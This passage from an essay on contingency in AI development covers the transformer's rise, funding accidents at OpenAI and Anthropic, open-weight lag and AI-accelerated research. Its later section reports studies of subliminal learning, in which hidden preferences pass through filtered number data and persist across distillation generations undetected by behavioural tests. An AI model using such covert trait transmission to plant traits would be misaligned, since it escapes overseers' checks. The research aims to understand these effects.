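Hooker argues that the lottery continues because chip makers now design for the winners. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made economic sense only if its main use lasted more than three years. Manufacturers therefore favoured calculations that were already popular. Capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. This adds a step to Arthur's model, since each adoption of a popular design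 encourages investment in chips and software that make the design more attractive to the next adopter.

By 2017, neural networks had been running on GPUs for years, and the transformer's designers deliberately replaced step-by-step processing with something that ran in parallel, so its fit with the hardware was not luck. Any accident came earlier, when a mass market for games produced GPUs. Even without games, parallel chips would probably have arrived, but later. Hooker notes that general-purpose chips began improving more slowly, which pushed manufacturers towards specialised hardware.

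Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, applies the hardware lottery to the transformer more aggressively, calling the transformer the path of least resistance. Seol points out that the brain's regions have different structures for different tasks, whereas AI developers use one repeated block for text, images and sound. But the brain had to evolve from earlier brains and run on very little energy, so its variety does not show that a computer would benefit from the same arrangement.

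### How strong is the lock-in?

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Should attention be all we need?* that machine learning is extremely path dependent because its course so far has been partly arbitrary and would be hard to change. Researchers have spent years developing software for neural networks and learning how to make them work. Anyone who tries a different approach has worse tools, less experience to draw on and a smaller chance of an exciting result.

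Fishman and Hancox-Li's best evidence concerns images. Transformers overtook *convolutional networks*, which scan an image for local patterns. Part of the gain came from other engineering improvements made around the same time, though many people credited attention. When researchers added some of these improvements to convolutional networks, the older design became competitive again on large image datasets. Fishman and Hancox-Li also mention metric learning, in which a model learns to measure how similar two things are. More than a decade of apparent progress there largely disappeared once researchers accounted for the newer methods' larger computing budgets.

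The image result supports path dependence of the first degree, since it suggests that two architectures were about equally good and developers favoured one because it was fashionable. It does not show that they chose the worse one. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that the only way to find out whether a neglected approach is better is to invest as much in it as in the dominant one. The reactors Cowan studied are hard to judge for the same reason.

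The difficulty of switching cannot explain every neglected idea, either. Biological neurons transform their inputs before adding them up, while artificial neurons transform the sum. According to Fishman and Hancox-Li, copying the biological version would often mean changing a single line of code, but few researchers have done so because they have little interest in imitating biology. But if the change brought a large benefit, researchers would probably have found it by now.

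The transformer lacks one important source of lock-in that the keyboard has. Typists had to learn a new layout, but chatbot users don't need to know which architecture they are using. A developer can therefore change architecture without persuading its customers to do anything, and if the new architecture is better, the developer keeps much of the profit. That is close to the situation in which Liebowitz and Margolis expect lock-in to fail. The remaining lock-in comes mostly from developers' chips, software and experience. The rival architectures with the best chance should therefore be those that run well on the same GPUs and can replace a transformer one part at a time.

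### The case that something like it was bound to win

The most influential argument that the transformer's dominance was not an accident comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human insight into a problem. Chess programs defeated the world champion through massive search, and learned methods overtook hand-designed ones in speech and vision. On this view, developers would have kept trying architectures until they found one that, like the transformer, kept improving as they spent more on computation. If the transformer's inventors had missed it, another team would have had every reason to find it or an equivalent.

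Sutton's argument and Hooker's can be reconciled, because how well a method exploits computation depends on which computers exist. A recurrent network would lose its main handicap on a very fast machine that performed one calculation at a time. Sutton's principle may explain why some highly scalable architecture won, and the history of chips helps explain why that architecture was the transformer.

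*Multiple discovery*, in which people independently make the same discovery, is also evidence for inevitability. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus. In AI, by Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that are mathematically equivalent to a simple form of attention, but almost nobody connected the two until decades later.

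As with Conway Morris's convergences, a list of repeated discoveries doesn't show how many discoveries were made only once. The discoverers also aren't fully independent, since they often read the same journals. *The structure of invention* (2007) warns that inventions arise in very different ways, some from one person working alone and others from several groups. A rediscovery can also come too late to help. Backpropagation was rediscovered, but neural networks still spent decades as a marginal field.

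*Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (Martin, 2013) describes a position between the two, held by the philosopher Ian Hacking. Hacking thinks that the questions scientists ask are contingent, but that once they have asked a question properly, the answer is in some sense inevitable. If the question is how to predict text as well as possible with thousands of GPUs, separate teams may well arrive at similar designs. A field that had spent the same decades asking how to learn from little data on a low-powered chip might have arrived at quite different ones. According to Martin, Hacking also warns that such arguments can become trivial, because a replay that must have the same questions, instruments and assumptions would obviously give the same results.

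### Transformers against their rivals

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared transformers with an older kind of recurrent network. The recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size, but fell behind later in the passage. This makes sense, because a recurrent network must fit all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can go back to the tokens themselves.

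Newer rivals keep the fixed-size summary but are much easier to train on GPUs. *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax, which allows a rearrangement. If k_i and v_i are the key and value of an earlier token and q is the current query, the result is

Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q.

The sum in the second pair of brackets no longer involves the query, so the model can store it as a single matrix and add to it as each token arrives. The work per token stays the same however long the text is. *State-space models* such as Mamba also update a fixed-size state, and their update rule is simple enough for a GPU to calculate many steps in parallel. Both kinds of model had to fit the existing chips before they could compete, as we would expect from the hardware lottery.

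*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from a text and at learning from examples in a prompt. A hybrid with attention in about 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Moonshot reported a similar result in 2025 for Kimi Linear, which has one layer of full attention for every three of linear attention. Under the same training recipe, it outperformed a model with full attention throughout and needed up to 75 percent less memory for storing earlier text.

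These experiments separate two features behind the transformer's success. Some way of looking back at exact tokens seems hard to replace, so it would probably reappear in most reruns of the field's history. Full attention in every layer looks more like a historical habit, which developers kept partly because it worked and they knew how to run it.

By late 2026, that habit had weakened considerably. Most of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention, and K3.1 Pro gave up full attention in the rest, so the leading open-weight model no longer uses the transformer's original attention in any layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine attention with Mamba layers. Such designs keep much of the transformer, including its stack of layers, and whether to call them transformers is partly a matter of taste. The leading closed developers publish too little to show whether they have moved in the same direction.

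The Chinese company MiniMax used mostly linear attention in its M1 model in 2025, then returned to full attention for M2 later that year. Its engineers explained that linear attention, which requires less computation, had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scales, and that the software for running it was less mature. Increasing returns would produce this gap in software, while the weaknesses in reasoning concern the quality of the design.

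*Diffusion language models* begin with a text in which every token is hidden, guess many tokens at once and improve the guesses over several rounds. LLaDA, a diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as a conventional model of similar size, and Google and the start-up Inception presented very fast diffusion models the same year. But these systems generally use a transformer to make the guesses, so they depart from left-to-right generation more than from the usual architecture. The open-weight leader, K3.1 Pro, still generates one token at a time.

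### Which traits depend on the architecture?

If the transformer won partly by accident, that matters only to the extent that other architectures would have given models different traits. The clearest differences are in cost and memory. Full attention makes long texts expensive to process, while architectures that compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary can't reliably recall it exactly. These properties affect what developers can charge and which tasks their models can handle, so they shape how people use AI even if nobody considers them part of a model's character.

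Knowledge, style and behaviour seem to depend much more on data and training than on architecture. Composer 2 has the same architecture as Kimi K2.5, yet Cursor's training made it a different kind of model. Waleffe and colleagues trained a hybrid and a transformer on the same data, and the models' average scores differed by less than three points. Test scores are a crude measure, and models with equal scores may still behave differently. But there is little reason to expect that a state-space model trained on the same conversations as a transformer would be noticeably more polite or less likely to cheat.

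The architecture may have influenced such traits indirectly, by making some kinds of training affordable. Transformers could learn efficiently from huge amounts of text, which gave developers a reason to collect as much human writing as they could find. An architecture that learned best by acting in simulated worlds might have produced models with far fewer human habits of speech. However, other scalable designs would have given developers the same reason to collect text, so this influence is not unique to the transformer.

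Readable reasoning, which matters for safety, may depend more directly on the architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive steps for each token. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down intermediate results and read them back, which is one reason reasoning models produce long working notes before they answer. These notes let people check some of what a model is doing, although they are not always a faithful record. An architecture that could repeat its internal calculations any number of times before writing a word would have less need for them. The Google team that introduced the transformer in 2017 wanted better and faster translation, and readable reasoning may have been a side effect.

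## Funding, timing and which developers survived

The transformer's designers had neural networks to build on because a few researchers kept working on them through decades when hardly anyone would fund the work. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic each came close to becoming part of another company. Accidents like these can affect which organisations exist, when a capability arrives or what the models are like, and an accident that decides one of these may barely affect the others.

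### The perceptron and its critics

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Navy. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, t. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such devices cannot do some simple tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, this would require

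t ≥ 0, w₁ > t, w₂ > t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, which contradicts the last condition because t is not negative. A network with an extra layer of units can do the task, but few researchers at the time knew a way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would prove "sterile".

In the usual story, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* ended support for neural networks until the 1980s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran calls this the official history and argues that the book's proofs did not settle the matter by themselves, because researchers interpreted them in different ways. The view that neural networks were a dead end prevailed as symbolic AI, which represents knowledge with explicit symbols and rules, became an established field with its own funding and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote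 the official history. The older version is still common in writing about AI, according to a 2020 essay published by Triple Ampersand.

If Olazaran is right, little might have changed without the book, since symbolic AI was already attracting the money. The field probably lost people and time when support fell, but some researchers continued the work. Alexey Ivakhnenko in Kyiv had been training networks with several layers since the 1960s, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan developed a forerunner of today's image-recognition networks in the 1970s.

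### Canada and the 2012 contest

One of the few later funders was CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has said that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because of a CIFAR fellowship. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, Hinton approached the institute again in the early 2000s. CIFAR (2024) names Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet among those who joined Hinton in proposing the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme, which began in 2004. Yann LeCun also became a member.

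CIFAR credits its researchers with kickstarting the AI revolution, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland made important progress outside the programme. If CIFAR had turned Hinton down, neural-network research would probably have continued with fewer people and weaker connections between them, and Toronto might not have become the field's most famous centre.

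In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, which tested how well programs could identify the objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per picture. Their network missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly everyone in image recognition was using neural networks.

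Without the Toronto team, another group would probably have produced a similar result soon, perhaps within a year or two, though the length of the delay is a guess. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group had already trained the same general kind of network on GPUs in 2011, and it beat human testers at recognising traffic signs.

It is much less likely that better funding after 1969 could have brought the result forward by decades. Krizhevsky trained the network for five or six days on two GPUs, each capable of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If they ran at a third of that speed, the total was

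2 × (1.6 × 10¹² / 3) × 475,000 seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could perform at most about 160 million operations a second and would have needed a century. Specialised chips might have helped, but a reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that they would have required more silicon than anyone could afford. Early computers saved silicon by reusing one small circuit for every calculation, which a highly parallel network cannot do.

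The contest also affected who worked where. Hinton's team formed a company and auctioned it that December. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu all bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google while Baidu was still willing to bid. Sutskever went to Google and left three years later to help found OpenAI. Nobody can know whether he would have helped found OpenAI if the team had sold to Baidu.

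### OpenAI's other possible owners

Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. With Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others, they announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In an email that Musk's lawsuit later made public, Altman warned that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone on the team. If enough had accepted, OpenAI might have ended within days. Google would have kept some of the researchers, so the loss to AI research as a whole would have been smaller than OpenAI's.

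Donors had promised $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they discussed creating a company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of it and be chief executive. Musk disputes much of OpenAI's account, but emails from the time document another option, attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he wrote to them that OpenAI had no chance of remaining relevant beside DeepMind without a dramatic change in its resources.

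Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Altman had reportedly pitched the company to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, after a chance meeting on a staircase at a conference. Microsoft also had a strong motive to invest that did not depend on this meeting. A month before the deal, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned Nadella in an email that Microsoft was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own version of one of Google's language models because its computers were inadequate.

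OpenAI had already built GPT and GPT-2 before Microsoft invested. The money let it use Microsoft's machines to train GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. Without that deal, OpenAI might have found another cloud company, or Google might have reached the same scale first. Google was building conversational models but was slow to release them. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Several organisations could therefore have launched the first popular chatbot of this kind, and the early accidents mainly affected which one did and when.

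### Anthropic and its first investors

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Some had led the work on GPT-3, and others had written the paper on scaling laws that compared transformers with recurrent networks. They took no weights with them, so Claude does not descend from GPT in that sense, but they brought experience that had taken OpenAI years to build.

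Anthropic's first large investment, $124 million in 2021, came from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round of $580 million in April 2022. FTX and a related company supplied about $500 million, or 71 percent of the two rounds combined. FTX collapsed seven months later, but Anthropic had already received the money. FTX's bankruptcy administrators eventually sold the Anthropic shares to other investors at a large profit.

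If FTX had failed before that round, Anthropic would have had to replace most of its funding before ChatGPT made chatbots attractive to investors. Google invested about $300 million soon after ChatGPT's release, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in 2023. It is uncertain whether either would have done so a year earlier. With less money, Anthropic might have survived as a small research group, or its founders might have joined Google.

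In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies under his leadership. Amodei declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board brought Altman back within days. The two developers' lineages could have merged that week, or most of OpenAI's could have continued inside Microsoft.

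It is harder to tell whether these events changed the models themselves. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, which would presumably not exist in its present form if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. But OpenAI also publishes a detailed description of how its models should behave, so the general idea of such a document did not depend on the split. The evidence is strongest that these events affected which companies exist, because investors and founders recorded the alternatives they rejected, while nobody recorded what a merged company's models would have been like.

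### Do early leads last?

An accident that puts one developer ahead has less effect if others soon catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how quickly open-weight developers catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, then counted the days until the open weights appeared.

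| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly describes a gap that "resets every release cycle".

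Epoch AI earlier put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at three months, compared with four months for the period since January 2026. The lag is longer in some areas. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on October 16, 2026, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, had only reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tracked these abilities since 2023, reports that the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed.

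Closed developers as a group have therefore kept their lead, usually by a matter of months, but this does not show how secure any one company is. Among open-weight developers, the leader has changed. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* identifies Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier. In the timeline of important open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), Llama models account for four of the seven releases from February 2023 to July 2024, but none of the eleven since. Ten of those eleven came from Chinese companies, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

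Llama had many of the advantages that protect a leader in Arthur's model, including a large community of users who wrote software for it and fine-tuned its weights. Yet users could switch to another open-weight model with little retraining or new equipment. Meta also lost some of the original Llama researchers, who founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025. Even so, Llama's early lead helped establish the practice of building on published weights, which its successors then used.

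A rich company can also fall behind and recover. According to Sina Tech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly doing well again?", 2026), SemiAnalysis declared in August 2026 that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Google released much stronger Gemini models that autumn. It could withstand a bad year because it had an enormous business, its own chips and no need to persuade new investors. A start-up in the same position might have lost the funding it needed to recover.

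Developers can recover without having the most money. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. It attributes K3's success to good execution in familiar areas such as data and architecture. DeepSeek had come close to the frontier by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies. Developers that arrive late can copy what worked and skip some of the failed experiments the leaders paid for.

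### Leads that feed on themselves

Leads could last longer in future if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer with the best model would have the best help building the next one. The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

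Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main measurement of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

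The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models alone could support a case for a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Including unreleased models makes that case harder to argue.

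A faster leader pulls away only if its followers do not speed up as well. Suppose a leader starts three months ahead and then works at twice the old pace, while a follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower has made 12 months of progress. The leader reached that level after s months, where

3 + 2s = 12,

so s = 4.5, and the lag has grown to 7.5 months. If both had doubled their pace, the lag would have shrunk to 1.5 months, because each would cover the same distance in half the time.

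Raschka and Epoch AI found lags of about three or four months, well below 7.5 months. This suggests that open-weight developers have accelerated too, although the comparison is rough because METR studied one company and included models that outsiders cannot use. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. On Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months still left closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

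Followers can speed up by using the leaders' released models to write code and run experiments, and by copying published methods. Unpublished methods are harder to copy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing it as information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If such information stays secret and companies keep their best models for their own researchers, leads may compound more strongly than they have so far.

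Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has begun to automate some parts of the work. Decrypt reported that month that Google attributed the model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. That would also favour companies that are already rich, but because they can spend more, not because AI is improving itself.

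In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of this work without greatly increasing the overall pace if the slowest steps still depended on people or computing power. Google may also have seen a real change between the two statements, but an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

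Companies may recognise such a change late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, before Anthropic said so. A compounding lead could therefore be several months old before rivals or governments noticed it.

### A shock that reaches everyone

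Anthropic survived the collapse of FTX partly because other investors still had money. A general financial crisis might leave those investors without money too. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Some of these companies invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on computing from those investors. Trouble at one company can therefore reduce both the funding and the sales of others.

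Shared exposure makes the number of developers a poor guide to their safety. Suppose that each of four developers has a 10 percent chance of losing its funding in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least three lose it is

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037,

or less than 0.4 percent. If one crash would hit all of them together, the probability is 10 percent.

In a crash, Google could fall back on advertising revenue, while a developer that spends more than it earns might have to sell itself within months, however good its models were. Chinese developers depend less on American lenders, but a worldwide fall in AI investment would still affect them. Published weights would survive, so other companies could keep building on Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot closed, but the future of Claude or GPT would depend on who bought the weights and whether the buyer wanted to continue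 the line.

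## What AI models inherit from their predecessors

If a company bought the weights of Claude or GPT and kept training them, its first models would probably be much like the old ones. How long the resemblance lasted would depend on which traits pass from one model to the next. The largest collection of AI family trees is on Hugging Face, where developers can record which model theirs came from. Laufer and colleagues used these records to compare related models in a set of 1.86 million. Some of the trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

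The study measured resemblance in metadata, the labels on a model's page that give its licence, languages, task and similar details. Laufer and colleagues treat this text as the model's DNA, but it does not record how the model behaves, and someone can change a licence label without changing the model's weights.

Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random changes would not produce this pattern. Suppose that each child independently swaps one of its parent's labels for the same new label with probability m. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match with probability

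(1 − m)² + m².

Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if m, the chance that a child's label differs from its parent's, is greater than one half. At m = 0.8, for example, a child matches its parent 20 percent of the time and its sibling 68 percent of the time. If the children switched to different labels, siblings would match less often. So for at least some labels, most children must have changed in the same way.

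Licences changed in only 15 percent of cases and tasks in 23 percent, so other labels probably contribute a good deal. One candidate is the tag that names a model's parent, which siblings share and the parent itself lacks. When licences did change, they tended to go from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that matched the direction of 84 percent of the changes. If the changes were random, no order would match much more than half of them. Models also tended to go from supporting many languages to only English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. These trends reflect what people and software do when they publish a fine-tuned model, whichever model they started from.

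### Preferences hidden in numbers

Researchers can study how models inherit behaviour by planting a trait in one model and looking for it in the next. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any references to owls from its answers, then fine-tuned a student model on what was left. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning, but mostly failed to appear when teacher and student were different models.

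Cloud and colleagues therefore tied the effect to *shared initialization*, which means that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument considers very small changes. Let a be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Ja, where the matrix J describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If training penalises the squared difference between the two outputs, the student's weights change by

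b = ηJᵀJa,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The two changes cannot point in opposing directions, because

a · b = η|Ja|² ≥ 0.

This holds whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different, and a · b could be negative.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed *steering vector* to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A student trained on number lists from that model learned a similar vector. When the team undid the student's change along that vector, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. In one model, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on which animal it chose,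 and students did not learn those preferences either. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would explain why preferences pass between them less easily.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start helps but is not necessary. They used small models whose pretraining they could compare closely, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They measured how much more probability a student gave to the target animal than a control student did after training on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the percentage of students that scored higher than every control, followed by the median gain among those students.

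| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Their median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
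| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians overstate how strong transfer between different models usually was, because they leave out students that failed to beat every control. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, 81 percent of students failed, and the median of 0.8 points covers only the rest. Still, far more students succeeded than chance would explain, and one gained 61 points.

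Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies. In Pythia, students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, but in OLMo they acquired only 5 to 36 percent.

A shared start mattered much less in another form of distillation, which developers increasingly use, where the student writes the text and the teacher provides its probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, preferences passed between different Pythia models about as reliably as within one. In a test that included larger models and other families, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals. When the team removed animal names from a version of the method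 that used only the teacher's top tokens, transfer fell sharply.

These results concern simple preferences in models not trained as chatbots. In Pythia, some of the strongest transfer between different models required such long training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

The comparison within a single model applies to models such as Composer 2, which started from Kimi K2.5's weights. A new pretraining run is more like the comparison between different starting weights, even when the same company trains both models. If a company trained its next base model on lists of numbers from its current one, I would expect little of a hidden preference to carry over. The new model could still pick up a habit that was visible in the text, because it would learn that as it learns anything else.

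### Ten rounds of copying

Vo and colleagues tested whether a hidden preference survives repeated distillation. They fine-tuned three copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples for each. Each copy produced 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter discarded any that contained words. The team trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, had it produce numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations.

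The three teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. That is still a clear effect, because the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

If every step had been as costly as the first, only 0.556¹⁰, or about 0.3 percent, of the answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth generation. In fact, the average fraction retained at each later step was

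(0.211/0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90.

The first step was different because the teachers had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned only from numbers. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off.

The trait could also be present without appearing in a model's answers. Qwen normally receives a short default instruction before each conversation, and the students had trained with it. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction of the teachers' preference. The team measured how each student's activations differed from the original model's and added that difference to the original model's activations. With no default instruction, the original model then mentioned owls in 19 percent of its answers. A test of behaviour in one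 setting could therefore miss a trait that a lineage still carries.

Chance affected which teachers passed on their preference. The team trained eight teachers the same way, changing only the random seed, which determined the examples they saw and some of their initial weights. All eight mentioned owls every time. But the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, because some teachers kept adding words. One such teacher produced so little usable data that it did not pass on its preference. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three successful teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so the average teacher might transmit less than these three did.

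*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson et al., 2026) studied traits that were visible in the training text, such as flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. In most experiments, each generation was the same original model trained on its predecessor's writing. The traits usually stayed constant or faded, though with enough examples one lasted at least 20 rounds. A trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of the 270 trials in which models wrote documents. Growth was also fragile. In one experiment with chat answers, starting with 26 examples instead of 24 made the trait decline rather than grow.

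Traits grew much more reliably when each generation continued from the previous one's weights and learned to prefer that generation's answers to the original model's. When every generation started again from the original weights, this growth mostly vanished. Small changes can therefore accumulate when models inherit weights, while a model that starts fresh can inherit only what its training data conveys. In some experiments, extreme growth also ruined the model, as when one superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely with lucky emojis.

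### Family resemblance among commercial models

Comparisons of commercial models can show whether a developer's models resemble one another, but they cannot isolate inheritance as these experiments do, because companies change many things at once between releases. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared the answers that 32 models from six families gave to 10,000 prompts. The study converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured the difference between two models as the average distance between their answers to the same prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the most similar other model came from the same family. Picking another model at random would give about five such matches, given the sizes of the families.

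The number fell to 14 when Qiao and colleagues compared the overall pattern of each model's answers without pairing them by prompt. Family also predicted similarity less well for recent models, several of which were most similar to a rival company's model.

The developer's influence may be clearer in some kinds of behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Across games of cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

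Affonso also compared the words in which the models explained their moves. A *silhouette score* measures how well each model fits with others from its developer:

s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

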